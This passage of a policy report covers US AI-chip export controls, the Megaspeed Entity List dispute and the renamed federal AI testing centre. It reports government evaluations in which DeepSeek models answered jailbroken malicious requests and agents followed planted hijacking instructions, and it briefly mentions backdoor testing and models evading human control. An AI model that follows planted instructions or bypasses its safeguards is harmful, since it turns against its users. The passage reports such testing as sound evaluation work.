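More recently, the New York Times reported that Tencent had a $7 billion deal to lease chips outside China from the American company Oracle (recounted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). When officials asked Oracle to cancel the deal, Kessler said that Lutnick had concerns because cancelling would halt a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

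Tencent is willing to spend billions on chips abroad, which suggests that Chinese developers still need large numbers of American chips. Restricting access would probably slow them in the short run, but it is much harder to tell whether it would also help Huawei catch up in the longer run.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Renting chips abroad had been legal for Chinese companies because BIS did not treat it as an export. BIS took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

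The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows this exemption by regulating the chips that customers rent. Anyone who ships advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS reviews applications case by case.

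"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Since an H200 scores about 15,800, the limit works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200 chips

A data centre in Japan could therefore rent 700 H200s to a Chinese company without a licence under this provision, but not 800. The cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3 would be about 2.7 times the size this limit allows. A laboratory that stayed just under the limit could still repeat that training run, but it would take about five months instead of two.

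Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips between them. BIS counts unlinked data centres separately, so a Chinese company might rent 700 chips in each of several places. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for running trained models.

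The rule also applies to chips already abroad. Operators that later start serving Chinese companies above the limit need a licence for the change of use. Those already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, so Chinese shopping and social media companies can keep renting chips to choose what users see.

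To make smuggling harder, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies operating there are exempt if the seller files reports. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Some provisions remain, such as a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Like the Diffusion Rule, the new controls target smuggling and rented computing power, but they set no national caps and require licences for far fewer countries.

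In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council (the president's foreign policy and security staff) wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super intelligence" has been the administration's official name for AI since autumn 2026.) Commerce supplied the legal authority and will handle the licences. BIS made the statement during a public dispute over how Commerce under Lutnick had treated one company.

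### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys advanced chips and rents their computing power to customers, including Chinese firms. Such rentals were legal before November 2026, but shipping controlled chips to China without a licence was illegal. The Information reported that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary had sent at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China over two years.

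Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That month BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

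The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, gave a less flattering account of the handover. According to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026), the newspaper reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) adds that the lawyer contacted investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Kessler. Commerce replied that it had acted "strictly by the book". The two accounts agree that the Justice Department took over, but not on why Commerce stopped.

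Caputo and Curi report that in May 2026 President Trump and other officials received a classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion that month and again in August, but Commerce did not act. Lutnick also declined to put about 100 other companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List.

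According to the same Axios report, which relies on six unnamed sources, Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on 5 November over the failure to restrict Megaspeed. Nvidia was facing allegations at the time of an affair between the two Huangs. After the confrontation, the group went to the Oval Office, where Lutnick warned that the restrictions would start a trade war with China. The other officials disagreed, and Trump approved the restrictions for a third time. Lutnick then offered to "develop some options and come back".

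A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. Bessent refused to discuss the meeting but confirmed the underlying dispute on television two days after the Axios report. Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months", he said, "but Commerce has the pen". The accounts of what happened in the Situation Room and Oval Office, however, come from anonymous sources.

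Commerce and the Justice Department defended their record by noting that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump. Those cases show that the administration pursued smugglers, but they do not explain why Megaspeed stayed off the list. Commerce may have considered a listing less urgent after Nvidia stopped supplying the company, although it would also have stopped other sellers.

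BIS filed the listing on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. It covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which now face a presumption of denial for all goods subject to American export rules. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed by 1 December.

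### How Commerce could delay the listing

Lutnick had no formal veto, since State, Defense and Treasury could together outvote Commerce on the End-User Review Committee within 30 days of a formal proposal. But Bessent did not say whether any department had made such a proposal, and officials who believed Commerce was about to act had little reason to force a vote.

A successful vote does not affect exporters until BIS publishes the listing as a rule, so Commerce can slow a decision by delaying the paperwork. This is probably what Bessent meant by "the pen". Lutnick could also take the matter to the president. One official told Axios that Lutnick had met Trump privately to change his mind about the export limits.

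President Trump could have ended the delay by insisting on a deadline. If the Axios account is right, he approved action three times in six months and let the first two approvals lapse, so the White House shares responsibility with Lutnick.

Congress is now examining the delay. The Senate Banking Committee invited Lutnick to a public hearing on 10 December. He withdrew, then agreed to testify after the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, threatened to compel him. *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he will instead give a sworn, transcribed interview behind closed doors on 17 December. House Democrats are separately asking whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead, influenced his decisions on chip exports.

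## The renamed safety institute and AI standards under Howard Lutnick, 2025 to 2026

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), left in February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. AISI was little more than a year old and many of its staff were recent hires, so cuts on that scale would have crippled it. NIST dismissed far fewer people, and AISI survived.

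The administration left AISI out of the Paris AI summit that February, where Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In March, Wired reported that NIST had asked the institute's research partners to drop "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from their tasks and to work on reducing "ideological bias". According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), an early draft of the renaming announcement left the institute's duties largely the same. When Commerce announced the change on 3 June, it dropped "safety" from the name and called the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

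### What changed when AISI became CAISI

Lutnick wanted the government to test models as a service to companies. A week before the renaming, he said at an awards ceremony that developers needed "a place to go" where someone could check whether a model was safe. "And we're not going to regulate it," he added, in remarks reported in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

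The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI six tasks, which overlap heavily with AISI's work:

| Work | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing agreements with developers | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes |
| Guidelines for developers | On safety and security | On security |
| Labelling and detecting AI-generated content | Yes | Not mentioned |
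| Risks to individual rights | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Evaluating rival countries' models, including for hidden backdoors | No | Yes |
| Resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology | No | Yes |

The statement also directed CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", which leaves less room for work on dangers that testers cannot yet demonstrate, such as a future model evading human control.

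Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The testing fits MacKenzie's reading, since AISI's published reports had already mostly covered biology, cyberattacks and software, but the choice of models CAISI later wrote about publicly fits Carvao's.

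### The AI Action Plan

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the department more work on testing and standards:

- CAISI would test advanced American models for national security risks, together with their developers.
- It would study advanced Chinese models and publish evaluations of them, including how far their answers follow Communist Party positions.
- It would look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems.
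- NIST would remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.
- NTIA would encourage small businesses to use open-weight models.

The plan also had Commerce help promote exports of American AI and look into chips that can report their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect. To discourage state AI laws, a December 2025 executive order directed NTIA to deny states with "onerous" AI laws the money left over from a $42 billion broadband fund after building networks.

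### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some public and others built privately by CAISI with universities and other federal agencies.

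The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Another American model performed similarly to DeepSeek's and cost 35% less to use on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that cheaper model as GPT-5-mini.

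The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Testers also tried hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on leading American models. On political questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

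Lutnick responded to the results by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

Hartford, who develops open models without the usual safeguards, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's weights, and accused NIST of failing to distinguish between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to China, and running a downloaded copy, which does not.

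This distinction matters for privacy, but it doesn't invalidate the security findings. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI tested downloaded weights, not DeepSeek's own service. The weaknesses were therefore in the model itself, so a company running it on its own servers would also have to guard against them.

Hartford also complained that CAISI had left out other open models, which tend to have weaker safeguards wherever they come from. CAISI did include OpenAI's gpt-oss, but one American open-weight model is a weak basis for separating the effects of openness from those of Chinese origin. Hartford's criticism that CAISI tested for Chinese political bias but not American bias was stronger. The results gave businesses good reason to test DeepSeek's models carefully before using them, but Lutnick's warning about foreign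 AI in general went well beyond what a study of one company could support.

### Later evaluations and the American lead

Hartford also objected that nobody outside CAISI could check its private benchmarks. Keeping them private is useful because developers can train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident. CAISI's next evaluations give some idea of what private tests add.

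NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It was then the most capable Chinese model, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro overtook it in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models that were about two months old, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

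CAISI measured the gap with a method from exam scoring that treats models as students and test tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated abilities from results on all its benchmarks and put them on a scale where an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead gives it odds of about 13 to 1, or a 93% chance of success.

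Private tests accounted for part of this gap. On a well-known public test of software engineering, V4 solved 74% of tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The small American model GPT-5.4 mini fell about as far as V4, from 73% to 41%, so V4's drop doesn't show that DeepSeek trained it for the public test. PortBench may be harder, and so better at separating the strongest models from the rest.

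CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, which addresses the suspicion that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail. But outsiders still cannot rerun the private benchmarks and have to trust CAISI, so its independence from politics is important.

CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model on cost, on five of the seven benchmarks it could compare. This reversed its 2025 finding on DeepSeek's costs, and the fact that CAISI published it suggests that the agency was not just producing propaganda.

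In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cybersecurity ability on par with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Its safeguards were mixed, though it seemed to resist jailbreaking and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models.

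These gaps are estimates of NTIA's "policymaking runway". If GLM-5.2 is typical, officials who find a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model may have only about four months to prepare for its spread.

### Agreements with companies

Most of CAISI's published evaluations were of foreign models, but most of its agreements were with American organisations. In 2026 it announced plans to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, none of which had signed up before Raimondo left office. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the department removed the details from its website in May without explanation. The removal did not end the agreements, and testing continued.

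NIST also lists an agreement to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI that federal offices might buy. A separate partnership with the company Scale AI produced DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of models in chemistry. FedScoop covered the benchmark in October in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### Changes of director and the pause on publishing

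In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI. The White House removed Burns four days later. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had tried to limit the military's use of its models. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Since then, the head of NIST has also been acting director of the center.

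CAISI was also losing influence to other agencies. On 2 June President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up classified tests of advanced models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported a week later that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order.

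Secrecy is sometimes justified, since details of what a model can attack, or how to defeat its safeguards, could help criminals. But if the government publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is testing models well or acting on what it finds. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In his letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Members of Congress asked more questions in August.

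The pause was not complete. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment in July, five weeks after the reported instruction, but in November this was still the latest model assessment on the center's website. CAISI has also continued to issue guidance. On 24 November, NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it.

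NIST also continued its other testing work. In July it launched a program that tests AI on data withheld from developers, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

### How much influence the tests had

A dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggested that CAISI's findings might carry little weight. Commerce used export controls to block foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos, but its own testers played only a minor part in the decision. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline and that Fall was briefed on its abilities. But the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members, in which Lutnick seems to have had less influence than Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent and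 Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

The department therefore had the legal power to restrict a model and some of the government's best experts on testing models. Paul Christiano was still the center's head of AI safety, but no rule required officials or companies to act on the center's findings.

In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document or the measures it would use, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). In September President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will check compliance. Lutnick had likewise promised testing without regulation. Because the test criteria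 are secret, the public has little way to judge whether this approach works.

### The move towards the White House

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as reported in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The second renaming changed little else. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

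The Information reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the report, in which a White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would mean he gave up some control voluntarily.

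In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) feared that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

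Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) gives some support to the second view. It too is close to the head of government, as its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. It has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credited it with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

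Access to the president therefore does not necessarily ruin a testing body, but the American arrangement has weaker protections. The center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its model assessments, and its informal reporting line makes it hard to establish who gave an instruction. Nobody has produced evidence that the White House altered a finding, but outsiders would find it hard to detect this without published results.

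### The budget and the House bill

The center has gained prominence but not yet much funding. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for 2026, the same as for 2024. ABC News reports that this is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts the center's funding at about $15 million by including a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. By either estimate, Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Its institute also has more than three times as many staff.

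On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law for the first time. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it. Transformer reports that House rules capped what the committee could authorize at $20 million, and that Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

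The bill would make the center harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but would not give the center power over companies. It also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and whether to give it more authority. A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have the center license private auditors of AI models. The largest developers would have to hire one, though they could ignore its recommendations.

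After the committee vote, Obernolte's bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
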